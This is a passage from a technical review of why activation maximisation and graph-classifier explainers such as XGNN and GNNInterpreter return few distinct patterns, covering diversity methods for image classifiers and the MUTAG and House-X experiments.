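Activation maximisation gets its variety from different starting points, but gradient ascent sends every start within the same basin to the same peak. If B's basin contains 5% of the starting points, ten independent restarts all miss it 60% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it takes 59 restarts, or 299 if the basin contains 1% of the starting points.

The size of a motif's basin need not reflect how many real inputs contain the motif. A motif that starts raising the score when only one or two edges are in place will attract most searches. A nitro group needs two bonds between three atoms, whereas three fused six-membered rings need 16 bonds between 14 atoms, and a half-built ring may not raise the score at all. Even if a classifier used both patterns equally often, a search could still find nitro groups nearly every time.

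Random starting points can also be less varied than they look. Wang and Shen fed 1,000 random graphs to their MUTAG classifier, and the average probability of "mutagenic" was only 0.068. A search for mutagenic molecules from such graphs would nearly always begin outside the class and quite possibly reach it by the same route each time. XGNN may not vary the starting point at all, since Yuan and colleagues suggest beginning every organic molecule with a single carbon atom. Differences between its outputs would then come from random choices during generation.

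More restarts of the same kind add variety slowly, as the figures show. A stronger optimiser would only find the same global maximum more reliably. Penalising a new result for resembling earlier ones addresses the cause more directly, as does starting the search from visibly different kinds of real input, provided it stays in the regions around those inputs.

### Edges drawn independently

GNNInterpreter in effect samples each edge independently from its learned probability, so its distribution over graphs cannot represent a choice between one motif and another.

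Suppose a classifier gives a score of 10 to a graph that is exactly motif A or exactly motif B, and 0 to any other graph. Each motif has three edges, and the two use different node pairs, so there are six independent coins, one per edge. To alternate between the motifs, three coins would have to come up heads together whenever the other three came up tails, which independent coins can't do. With all six probabilities at 0.5, A and B each appear once in 64 draws, so 1 draw in 32 is a motif and the average score is 0.31. Moving A's edges to 0.6 and B's to 0.4 raises the success rate from 3.1% to 5.1%. The rate keeps rising as the probabilities move further apart, until A's edges are at 1 and B's at 0. Every draw then scores 10, and B never appears.

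Adding an entropy bonus does not recover B. With $\tau = 1$, an even mixture of the two motifs would be worth 10.69, but no setting of the six coins produces it. Committing to A is worth just over 10, while leaving all the coins at 0.5 is worth 4.5. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that when a model cannot represent the ideal distribution and the regularisation is weak, the best distribution it can reach tends to be concentrated on very few outputs. For the six coins, this can be checked by hand.

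Chanpuriya, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Edge Independent Graph Models*, prove a broader limit. They define the overlap $Ov$ as the expected number of edges that two independent draws share, divided by the expected number of edges in one draw, $V$. An overlap of 1 means that the model has memorised a single graph. If $P$ is the matrix of edge probabilities, with zeros on the diagonal, its squared entries add up to $2 \cdot Ov \cdot V$. The expected number of triangles is a sum of products of three entries, and therefore

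$$\mathbb{E}[\text{triangles}] = \tfrac{1}{6}\operatorname{tr}(P^3) \le \tfrac{1}{6}\big(2 \cdot Ov \cdot V\big)^{3/2} = \tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{3}\,(Ov \cdot V)^{3/2}$$

For graphs with 20 edges on average, the ceiling is 42 triangles at an overlap of 1, about 5 at 0.25 and 1.3 at 0.1. A model of this kind therefore cannot combine many triangles with much variety. Similar limits hold for longer rings, although for graphs as small as the MUTAG molecules they are too loose to rule out much. The effect is visible in large networks. Chanpuriya and colleagues cite tests on a citation network with 2,802 triangles, in which none of the models produced more than 1,461 on average.

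Wang and Shen defend independence by arguing that it applies only when GNNInterpreter draws a graph. During training, the gradient passes through the classifier's message passing, so the edge probabilities influence one another. This is correct, and it explains how the method can assemble a coherent motif, but the influence ends when training does. The six coins in the example also influence one another during training, and as a result they all converge on A.

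Drawing more samples from the finished distribution won't recover B. A mixture of two independent-edge distributions, with a random choice between them for each graph, would recover it, as would a generator that turns a shared random code into all the edges at once. XGNN avoids this particular problem because each new edge depends on the graph built so far. *On the Role of Edge Dependency in Graph Generative Models* (2023) arranges graph models in three nested levels, from independent edges to full dependence, and derives a separate limit on triangles for each.

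### Copies of the same motif

The classifier can also reward repetition within one graph. Many GNNs add up the node features to get a vector for the whole graph (sum pooling). If the next layer is linear and the copies of a motif don't interfere with one another, each copy raises the logit by the same amount. The score then keeps rising as the motif repeats, so the graph grows until some limit stops it. Yuan and colleagues cap the number of steps and nodes. Wang and Shen penalise graphs with too many edges, and state that the penalty is meant to stop repeated patterns from growing without bound.

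A size limit restricts how many copies fit in a graph, but not which structures are copied. Suppose each copy of A adds 3 to the logit, each copy of B adds 2.9, both take three edges, and the limit is 15 edges. Five copies of A add 15 to the logit, and swapping one for B reduces the total to 14.9. This is the same linear objective as in the first cause, applied within a single graph, so the highest-scoring graph contains no copies of B.

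Averaging the node features weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. A molecule might have six carbon atoms that contribute nothing and one or more nitro groups of three atoms each, all of which count fully as evidence. The nitro share of the average is then 0.33 with one group, 0.50 with two, 0.60 with three and 0.71 with five. Each added group still raises the average, but by less. So the five nitro groups in a molecule that GNNInterpreter generated for the mutagenic class don't imply that the classifier uses sum pooling. With max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature, a second identical copy would add nothing. However, an explainer can't change the pooling, because it is part of the classifier being explained.

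The explainer can maximise a different score, such as the softmax probability. If the other class has a logit of 0, two copies of A already give a probability of 0.998, so all further copies together can add at most 0.002. A rule that counts each kind of motif once would remove the incentive to add copies, but someone would have to specify the motifs in advance. The rule would also hide a real property of the classifier if the number of copies affects its decisions.

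### Pulling every output towards the class average

The last cause is a term meant to keep the outputs realistic. GNNInterpreter's objective includes the cosine similarity between the generated graph's embedding and the average embedding of the training graphs in the class. An embedding here is the single vector that the classifier computes for a whole graph. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

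Suppose 70% of a class has nitro groups and the embedding $(1, 0)$, while the other 30% has fused rings and the embedding $(0, 1)$. The average is $(0.7, 0.3)$. Its similarity to the nitro molecules is 0.92, and to the fused rings 0.39. If the split were 90 to 10, the figures would be 0.99 and 0.11. A fused-ring molecule therefore starts at a disadvantage even when the classifier gives both kinds the same logit, and the rarer the kind, the greater the disadvantage. The highest similarity of all, 1, goes to a graph whose embedding mixes the two kinds in proportions of 7 to 3, which may resemble no real molecule. (Real embeddings of the two kinds would seldom be at right angles, and the gap would then be smaller.)

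Restarts don't help either, because every run compares its outputs with the same class average. Giving the comparison term less weight reduces the pull towards that average, but when Wang and Shen removed the term for the mutagenic class, the logit went up and the nitro groups disappeared from the molecules they show. A more accurate estimate of the average wouldn't help, since the average itself is the wrong target for a class with two kinds of example. Comparing each output with the nearest real example, or with the average of its own cluster, would remove the minority's disadvantage. The explainer might still never produce a minority example, because an output that perfectly matches the nitro cluster would satisfy the term every time. Ensuring that both kinds appear would require comparing the whole set of outputs with the whole class.

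## Image classifiers and the attempts to vary their optimised images

Between 2009 and 2019, researchers tried at least five ways of producing more than one optimised image for a single unit of an image classifier. The networks they used are now old, and they judged most of the results by eye. A few experiments included controls, which help to show whether the extra images are meaningful.

### What different starting points return

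Erhan and colleagues' test with nine random starts is the usual evidence that activation maximisation keeps returning the same picture. They compared the results by eye and checked that the final activations were close together, and they published some of the pictures but not the activations. Their digit networks had only unsupervised training, which uses no labels, so no unit had yet learned to separate one class from another. The test therefore can't be used to determine whether the output for a class has one peak or several.

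Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied a real classifier, a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes). One hidden unit near the output responds to photographs of turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. They searched for images that strongly activate this unit, starting from blurred averages of very different photographs, such as faces and cars, and the searches kept ending at something like a turtle wearing goggles. The searches may have collapsed onto one of several kinds of image that activate the unit. But most of the photographs contain a round outline that vaguely resembles goggles, so the unit may instead respond to a single feature. Nguyen and colleagues tried two methods that trace an activation back to the pixels, and neither settled the question.

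These explanations are easier to tell apart when the experimenter already knows what the unit responds to. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) used a model of a complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation, wherever the light and dark bars fall. Their model kept more than 80% of its maximum response for every position of the bars, but one position gave a slightly stronger response than the others. Of six searches from random noise, four returned that position. Those four searches correctly found the maximum, but anyone looking at the results would miss the cell's most important property, which is that it responds strongly wherever the bars fall.

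In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images instead of using gradient ascent. Their program mutated images at random and kept the image that the classifier had scored highest so far for each class. After 5,000 generations, the images for the ImageNet classes had a median softmax probability of 88%, although a person would seldom guess the class from the picture. Separate runs found different kinds of image for the same group of classes, such as three classes of lizard, and the researchers concluded that there are many ways to fool the network for each class. They chose the published pictures to show this variety but did not measure it.

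The runs agreed much more on handwritten digits. Images evolved for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars, those for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half, and 50 further runs gave similar patterns. This agreement may be correct, since images of a digit vary less than images of a lizard. The ImageNet result shows that very different pictures can score highly for one class, but most of those pictures look nothing like photographs, so they provide little information about how many kinds of evidence the classifier uses on ordinary inputs.

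### Copies of one texture

Many of the evolved images repeat one pattern across the whole picture, like the buttons on a remote control. The evolutionary method alone could have caused this, because each image came from a small network that computes a colour from a pixel's position, and such networks tend to produce symmetry and repetition whatever the goal. To test whether the repetition also raised the probability the classifier assigned, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. The probability fell slightly in many of the images, so the extra copies had contributed to it.

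They don't report the average fall in probability, and a small fall can correspond to a larger loss of evidence for the class. If the probability drops from 0.9999 to 0.999 while the other classes' logits stay the same, the class's logit has dropped by 2.3.

Gradient ascent also produces repetition within a single image. The images of Simonyan and colleagues showed the same feature, such as a fox's ears, many times over. Nguyen and colleagues explain in the 2016 paper that when the target is an ostrich, each step both sharpens the ostriches already in the picture and draws fragments of new ones, and the gradient doesn't separate the two. They therefore began with heavy smoothing, which tends to leave one blurry object in the middle, and then sharpened mainly the central pixels. The resulting images had far fewer duplicates, though the method doesn't guarantee a single object. It makes each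 picture easier to read but doesn't make a set of pictures more varied.

In 2014, the three researchers took the repetition as a sign that networks learn local textures and little of an object's overall structure. Two years later, their improved searches produced whole objects in sensible settings from the same type of classifier, and they concluded that networks do learn global structure. Repetition in an optimised image is therefore weak evidence about what a classifier has failed to learn.

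### Starting from clusters of photographs

The main proposal in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* concerns facets, the distinct kinds of input that excite the same unit or class. Red, green and yellow peppers all belong to the class "bell pepper". Nguyen and colleagues suspected that an ordinary search pushes different areas of the picture towards different facets and ends in a jumble. Their remedy leaves the objective alone and changes only the starting image:

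1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network, and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each.
2. Compress each record to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that draws a map on which similar items lie close together.
3. Divide the map into $k = 10$ clusters with the k-means algorithm.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel.
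5. Run activation maximisation from each of the ten average images.

For "bell pepper", this produced images of a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. For "movie theater", it produced rows of seats and the outside of the building by day and by night. The images of bow ties included some on cats.

One result suggests that the search does more than touch up the average image it starts from. For the "ostrich" output, the researchers also clustered the images that activated it most strongly, whatever their labels, and one cluster consisted mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. When the search started from that cluster's average, it still produced ostriches. In another test, they started the search from blends of two photographs that belonged to different facets. It often ended at one facet or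 the other rather than at a hybrid, which suggests that the score has separate peaks.

The optimised images sometimes omitted a facet of the class. For example, searches that began from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper ended at a whole pepper. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with the class, in which case the omission is correct. Or whole peppers may have a larger basin of attraction, in which case the explainer has missed something. Nguyen and colleagues mention both possibilities but don't decide between them.

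Some of the pictures also scored higher for a class other than the intended one. One "grocery store" facet scored highest for "custard apple" and another for "fig". Photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit, and the network can give such a photograph both the store and fruit labels. However, a picture that scores higher for "fig" than for "grocery store" is doubtful evidence of what leads the network to classify an image as a grocery store.

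The user chooses the number of facets. Set to ten, the k-means algorithm returns ten clusters whether the class has two facets or fifty, and Nguyen and colleagues call finding the true number an important open question. The procedure is also bound to blur rare facets, because a facet that makes up 1% of the class has only about 13 photographs and each average uses 15. The researchers did not measure how much of the class the ten pictures accounted for, and they picked several of the published examples by hand to show variety.

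### Switching off part of the network

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, had earlier tried changing the network instead of the starting image. Their network, of the AlexNet type, ends in three fully connected layers, numbered 6 to 8, of which the last computes the logits. The gradient that drives the search passes through all of them:

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x} = w_c\, m_7 W_7\, m_6 W_6\, m_5\, \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}$$

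Here $\Phi$ is the output of the earlier layers, $W_6$ and $W_7$ are trained weights, and $w_c$ is the weight vector for the class. Each $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros that marks which units are active. The image normally determines the masks, but Wei and colleagues set them by hand so that the gradient could pass only through chosen units.

Random masks make some sense for this network because its training used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in layers 6 and 7 at each step and so produces something like a collection of overlapping networks. Wei and colleagues drew two masks for a class and ran the search twice with each, from different random starts. Changing the mask altered the pose, species, layout or scale of the object, while changing the start had a smaller effect on the style. This is one of the few direct comparisons for class outputs. It agrees with the finding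 that random starts add little, but it relies on a few pictures compared by eye.

They also let only part of the image area through to the class output. The search produced dog heads everywhere for "terrier", but for "monastery" it produced domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom.

A picture optimised for half the units might excite the whole network less, so each result needs scoring again with every unit switched on. Random masks also don't show how many facets remain to be found. In the 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues object that the method had shown only two facets per class and had no systematic way to find the rest.

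Wei and colleagues make an observation that complicates counting facets. The logits are weighted sums of the activations in layer 7, so if two sets of activations both put the same class on top, every mixture of the two does too. Each class therefore occupies a single region of that layer, with no gaps. The division between red and green peppers comes from where the photographs lie in that region, not from a boundary in the classifier. The peaks among images can still be separate, because many mixtures of activations don't correspond to any image.

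### Rewarding distance between images

A more direct approach is to optimise several images at once and reward them for being different. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did this for GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. For each image they compute a Gram matrix, whose entry $G_{ij}$ multiplies the responses of filters $i$ and $j$ at each position and adds up the products. It records which features occur together but not where, and so describes the style of a picture more than its layout. The search then maximises the usual activation plus a diversity term:

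$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \ne a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a) \cdot \operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\, \lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the Gram matrices of images $a$ and $b$, so the term is largest when the styles differ most. With the term added, optimising images for one hidden unit produced several kinds of ball instead of a single picture, and optimising for another produced cats, foxes and car bodies.

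How far apart should the images be, and by what measure? Nguyen and colleagues still listed this as an open question in their 2019 survey, though Cadena and colleagues had offered an answer the year before. For a batch of $n$ images, they maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n y(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^n \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

where $y$ is the activation of the unit, $P$ is the probability that a separate model of natural images assigns to the picture, and $d$ is the distance between two images in the activations of the preceding layer. They doubled $\lambda$ step by step from 0.02 to 20.48. For each unit, they kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 90% of what the unit reached without the distance term.

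The formula uses the smallest distance between any two images because a large average doesn't guarantee an even spread. The position of a set of stripes can be written as an angle, with 360° bringing the pattern back to where it began. Three images at 0° and three at 180° have the same average separation as six images spaced 60° apart, 108°, but the smallest separation is 0° in the first set and 60° in the second. When Cadena and colleagues applied their objective to the model of the complex cell, with a threshold of 80%, the images spread evenly over all positions.

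Cadena and colleagues then turned to VGG-19, also an ImageNet classifier. In one early layer with 256 units, the smallest distance between images grew by a factor of at least 2, and for some units by up to 100, while the average activation fell by no more than 10%. The factor of 100 partly reflects how nearly identical the images were to begin with, so these figures are also the best measurement of how little variety random starts provide. The clustering method may miss this sort of variety. In the 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeable facets in the first two layers of their network, whereas Cadena and colleagues found units with varied images even in the early layers of VGG-19. However, the networks differ, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods.

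### A second unit, or noise with a learned prior

Another way to force a difference is to activate a second unit at the same time. Nguyen and colleagues describe a search that maximises the "candle" and "castle" outputs together and produces a castle on fire, while "candle" with "piano" produces a candle standing on a piano. Both pictures strongly activate the "candle" output but look nothing alike. However, the user has to choose the second unit, from 999 candidates in a network with 1,000 classes, so the difference between the pictures comes from the user's choice. A castle on fire shows that the "candle" output responds to flames in an odd setting, but not that the network learned burning castles as a facet of the class.

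The remaining method adds random noise at every step, along with a learned idea of what images look like. The survey presents it under the name Plug and Play Generative Networks. As in the search over codes described earlier, a trained generator $G$ turns a code $h$ into an image, and the code changes according to

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p_c(G(h_t)) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(h_t) + \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

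The first gradient moves the code towards images that the classifier assigns to the class. The second uses a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to repair corrupted codes, to move the code towards those typical of real images. The last term is random noise with variance $\epsilon_3^2$, which keeps the search moving so that one long run passes through many images.

Without the noise, this is ordinary activation maximisation with a realism term. If both step sizes equal a small $\epsilon$ and the noise has variance $2\epsilon$, the method becomes a sampler whose codes settle into a distribution proportional to $p(h)\,p_c(G(h))$. This distribution is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with $\log p_c$ as the score and $\tau = 1$, so the method addresses the objective as well as the search.

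Using noise with too small a variance raises that distribution to the power $2\epsilon/\epsilon_3^2$. Suppose two kinds of image, equally spread out, should appear 60% and 40% of the time. With a tenth of the required variance, the power is 10 and the shares become 98% and 2%. Even with the right variance, a run can stay near one kind of image for a long time before crossing to another. Searching over codes instead of pixels makes this crossing easier.

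Nguyen and colleagues, who also developed the method, report that it produces more diverse images than their earlier generator-based search. That search used no noise and tended to return images much like the nine real ones that most activate the unit. The survey does not include a measurement of the increase in diversity.

As the survey points out, a strong prior makes it harder to tell which features come from the classifier. In one reassuring experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels in the wrong order. The earlier method then produced pictures with the wrong colours, although its generator had been trained on normal photographs. The generator could therefore produce images unlike those in its training data, but it might still fail to show a facet that differs from that data by more than a change of colour.

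### Does the unit care about the differences?

An objective that rewards differences between images will produce them even if the unit responds to only one thing. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their diversity term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and it blends kinds of ball that a person would want separated, such as footballs and tennis balls. A user who asks for ten images of a unit that responds to a single pattern could get that pattern ten times with different irrelevant details, and mistake it for ten patterns.

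The reply to the objection that the distance term creates the variety is to set a threshold on the activation. If six very different images all excite the unit at more than 90% of its maximum, the unit does respond to all six, even if the distance term pushed them apart. Cadena and colleagues tested the term's influence in several ways. One test used a simple cell, which responds to stripes only in one position. It did not maintain its activation under the distance term as well as the complex cell did. Another used a copy of VGG-19 with random weights, whose units tolerated far less variety than the trained ones. The term therefore doesn't create the same variety in every unit, and the architecture alone doesn't explain the variety found in the trained network.

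Cadena and colleagues also checked one kind of difference separately. Some of the varied images suggested that a unit responds to a grid of lines no matter where the lines fall. If so, it should respond to any piece cut from a large grid. To test this, they optimised an image twice as wide as the unit's receptive field to maximise the unit's average activation over all possible crops. Activation stayed high for units of this kind but fell substantially for units that had seemed to respond to a shape in a fixed place. The early layers of ResNet-50, a newer classifier trained on the same photographs, contained hardly any units that responded to a pattern regardless of its position. If the method itself had created the differences between images, there would be no reason for them to appear in one network and not the other.

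So the reply holds up well for early layers, except that the threshold applies to the batch average. Five images at 100% and one at 40% average exactly 90%, so a single poor image can pass. Requiring 90% from every image would prevent this.

The reply is less convincing for whole classes, because a classifier can tolerate a difference without using it as evidence. Suppose a classifier recognises peppers by their shape and shine and ignores colour. Red, green and yellow peppers would all score highly, and a diverse set would show all three, even though the classifier uses only one pattern. Another classifier might have learned red peppers and green peppers separately and fail on yellow ones. Optimising images for either classifier could produce the same red and green pictures. Changing only the disputed feature and measuring the score again would tell them apart, for example by painting the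 red pepper yellow or erasing the eyes that the diversity term added. If the score barely changes, the classifier was not relying on that feature.

Nguyen and colleagues ran this kind of check on a network that generates image captions. They searched for images that would produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches with no birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still included a bird.

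Working with real photographs also guards against a problem that no diversity term can solve. All these methods rely on the assumption that an optimised image activates a unit for the same reasons as a photograph does, but this is not mathematically guaranteed. Someone could add to a classifier a few units that respond to the noisy images from which searches begin, and connect them so that the gradient always leads to a picture of that person's choice. These units would stay inactive on photographs, so the classifier would give photographs the same labels as before. Every search would return the planted picture, and adding a diversity term would produce variations on it. An ordinary network may also process noise and photographs differently without being designed to.

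Photographs can confirm what a diverse set of optimised images suggests about a unit, or show that the set is misleading. For one unit in GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues first got an image with two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they guessed that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. They then looked through the photographs that excite the unit and found dogs, and a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

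## Graph classifiers and the graphs their explainers return

XGNN and GNNInterpreter search for graphs with a high class score, and the papers that introduced them use that score as their main evidence of success. Neither paper measures how much the generated graphs differ. A few of the papers' other experiments, and other researchers' later attempts to use the methods, give a better idea of what the explainers leave out.

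### Building a graph one edge at a time

Yuan and colleagues treat building a graph as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a generator takes a series of actions and learns from rewards. The state is the unfinished graph $G_t$. An action adds one edge, either between two existing nodes or from an existing node to a new one, whose type comes from a fixed list such as the seven atoms of MUTAG. The policy, which chooses the action, is itself a GNN. It gives each existing node a probability of being the start of the new edge, samples a node from those probabilities, and then chooses the other end in the same way.

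The reward for reaching $G_{t+1}$ is

$$R_t = \Big(p_c(G_{t+1}) - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(p_c(\tilde{G}_j) - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

Here $p_c$ is the softmax probability and $\ell$ is the number of classes, so a graph that scores no better than chance gets no reward. The graphs $\tilde{G}_j$ are $m = 10$ trial completions of $G_{t+1}$, included so that a step can be rewarded even if its benefit appears only later. $R_{\text{rules}}$ is negative if the graph breaks a hand-written rule, for example by having too many nodes or an atom with more bonds than its valency allows. If the reward is negative, the program removes the new edge.

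This reward does not depend on which graphs the generator has already produced. With two classes, a graph with a probability of 0.99 receives 0.49 from the first term every time it appears. The baseline $1/\ell$ also stays fixed as the generator improves, so the motif it settles on can depend on chance early in training.

Yuan and colleagues show selected results for MUTAG. Starting from a carbon atom, the generator produced carbon rings and NO2 groups for the mutagenic class, and many graphs with chlorine for the non-mutagenic class. They then tried other starting atoms for the mutagenic class, with at most five atoms per graph. Rings and nitro groups appeared again, but some graphs contained chlorine and were still classified as mutagenic. Yuan and colleagues regard these graphs as a sign of a possible flaw in the classifier. The choice of starting atom also affects which patterns a user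 sees, as does the size limit. A six-carbon ring can't fit in five atoms, so graphs of this size can't reveal whether the classifier uses one.

### Learning a probability for every edge

GNNInterpreter needs no hand-written rules. Wang and Shen maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{G \sim P}\big[f_c(G) + \mu \cos\big(\psi(G), \bar{\psi}_c\big)\big]$$

where $f_c$ is the logit, $\psi(G)$ is the graph's embedding and $\bar{\psi}_c$ is the class average. They set the weight $\mu$ to 10 for MUTAG, so that the average embedding would implicitly convey the rules of chemistry, and to 1 for the other datasets. The distribution $P$ gives each possible edge its own probability $\theta_{ij}$ and each node its own probabilities for the possible types, all independent of one another.

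During training, a number between 0 and 1 replaces each yes-or-no edge:

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\omega_{ij} + \log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon)}{0.2}\right), \qquad \omega_{ij} = \log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}}$$

The random number $\epsilon$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For an edge with $\theta = 0.7$, drawing $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives 0.99, and $\epsilon = 0.2$ gives 0.06. The result exceeds one half in 70% of draws and usually lies near 0 or 1, so the classifier receives something close to a real graph. The gradient exists because $\tilde{a}_{ij}$ is still a smooth function of $\omega_{ij}$. Each training step averages over ten such graphs. Besides the penalty on too many edges, another penalty pushes edges that share a node towards similar probabilities, which helps keep the graph connected. After training, GNNInterpreter draws ordinary graphs from the learned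 probabilities.

### A thousand graphs with the same score

Wang and Shen generated 1,000 graphs per MUTAG class with each method and ran the classifier on them. GNNInterpreter's graphs had an average probability of 1.000 for both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.000. XGNN's graphs averaged 0.986 ± 0.057 for the mutagenic class and 0.991 ± 0.083 for the non-mutagenic class. Wang and Shen take the zero standard deviation as a sign that GNNInterpreter consistently finds the most representative graphs. However, either a thousand copies of one molecule or a thousand very different molecules that all score close to 1 would produce the same figures.

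Their appendix includes a case where the standard deviation was again 0.000 and the generated graphs had no variety. They ran XGNN on Is_Acyclic, a synthetic dataset of graphs with and without cycles, and it never produced a graph with more than two nodes. Nodes in this dataset have no types, so two nodes joined by an edge can form only one graph.

A larger spread in scores can come from failures instead of variety. GNNInterpreter's 1,000 graphs for a synthetic class called House had a mean score of 0.918 and a standard deviation of 0.268. With that mean, the standard deviation can be at most $\sqrt{0.918 \times 0.082} = 0.274$, which happens when every graph scores either 0 or 1. The reported figure is so close to this maximum that nearly all the graphs must have scored near 0 or 1, so roughly 8% of them failed.

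For other classes, the thousand graphs may be almost identical. Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues (2024), who repeated the experiments in *[Re] GNNInterpreter*, note that the original 1,000 graphs came from a single trained interpreter, and that changing one edge of a small graph can take its probability from 1 to 0. Their runs allowed up to 20 nodes, which makes 190 possible edges. For the House-X class, the original average probability was 0.999. If any wrong edge took the probability to 0, each edge could be wrong in only about five of every million draws, and about 999 of the 1,000 graphs would be the same. The graphs could vary more if most edges make no difference to the score. Counting the distinct graphs would have shown how much they vary.

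### Five nitro groups in one molecule

The graph that Wang and Shen show for the mutagenic class contains five nitro (NO2) groups. This is repetition within one output, and a further test suggests that it reflects how the classifier works. They attached five groups of three nodes to each of 1,000 random graphs of 5 to 10 nodes. They varied how many of these groups were nitro groups and filled the others at random.

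| Nitro groups attached | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs classified as mutagenic | 1.6% | 3.5% | 8.3% | 24.2% | 60.4% | 92.9% |

The number of nitro groups clearly affects the decision, so a picture with five of them shows something true about the classifier. But the classifier probably uses other evidence too. The XGNN graph that Wang and Shen show for comparison has a single NO2 group, which they count against XGNN. However, XGNN's graphs averaged 0.986 on this classifier, which almost never classified random graphs with one nitro group as mutagenic. Unless the displayed graph is an exception, something else in it must have raised the score.

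The real molecules also suggest that the classifier uses evidence other than nitro groups. An average MUTAG molecule has 18 atoms, and four nitro groups plus one six-carbon ring would take up all 18. Many mutagenic molecules must therefore have fewer than four nitro groups, but the classifier still identifies the class well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.96. The random graphs in the test may contain evidence against the class that real molecules lack, or the real molecules may contain further evidence for it, such as carbon rings.

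Rings do matter in at least one other MUTAG classifier. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* describes hidden units that detect carbon rings and others that detect NO2, and the ring detectors typically contributed much more to the prediction. The XGNN graphs shown for the same classifier's mutagenic class contain no carbon rings. Of all the experiments with these two explainers, this one comes closest to showing that an explainer missed a pattern the classifier uses. However, only a few graphs are shown, and more runs might have produced a ring.

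When Wang and Shen tested without the similarity term, the two graphs they show had much higher logits than the two generated with it, and contained no NO2. Nitro groups therefore aren't what maximises this class score, though Wang and Shen dismiss the graphs without them as too far from real molecules to be informative. The classifier labels at least two kinds of graph as mutagenic, and $\mu$ determines which of them the user sees.

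This result may not be reliable. When Vasilcoiu and colleagues changed $\mu$ from 10 to 0, the generated graph stayed the same for 19 of 20 random seeds. Their classifier had an accuracy of 0.83, while Wang and Shen report 0.95, so it may not be the same network. In all 100 runs for the mutagenic class, Vasilcoiu and colleagues got average probabilities above 0.9, but the graphs resembled neither the molecules in the dataset nor the original graph with five nitro groups.

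### The House-X test

The most informative experiment on what a single displayed graph leaves out uses Motif, a synthetic dataset. Each node has one of five colours, and a graph's class depends on which of four small motifs it contains. One of these motifs, House-X, is a house whose square also has both diagonals. Graphs in a fifth class, Others, contain a motif with one edge missing. The classifier labelled 99.64% of test graphs correctly.

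The graph that GNNInterpreter displayed for House-X had a probability of 1, but it was not a House-X. Wang and Shen compared it with the real motif and guessed the rule the classifier had learned. Under this rule, the orange and red nodes each have three neighbours, none of them purple, and the green and blue nodes each have four neighbours of different colours. They found nine motifs that satisfy the rule, only one of which is the real House-X. For each of 5,000 base graphs, they attached each motif in turn to the same node, then ran the classifier on all 45,000 resulting graphs.

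| Motif attached | Classified as House-X, out of 5,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong motif 1 | 3,566 | 71% |
| Wrong motif 2 | 2,749 | 55% |
| Wrong motif 3 | 3,192 | 64% |
| Wrong motif 4 | 3,030 | 61% |
| Wrong motif 5 | 2,817 | 56% |
| Wrong motif 6 | 4,403 | 88% |
| Wrong motif 7 | 3,318 | 66% |
| Wrong motif 8 | 3,304 | 66% |
| The real House-X | 4,990 | 99.8% |

The classifier put every remaining graph in Others, the correct class for the eight wrong motifs. It therefore classifies at least nine structures as House-X more than half the time. The main figure shows only one graph for the class, and that graph isn't the real motif that defines the class in the data.

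If the explainer is meant to sample all high-scoring inputs, one graph is far too few, and the explainer has collapsed. If it is meant to show the features the classifier uses, the nine motifs may all be examples of a single feature. Wang and Shen could guess that feature from the displayed graph because they knew the real motif and could compare the graph with it, which a user with a real dataset usually can't do. They also worked out the eight wrong motifs from the rule instead of generating them with GNNInterpreter, so the test doesn't show whether more runs would have found them.

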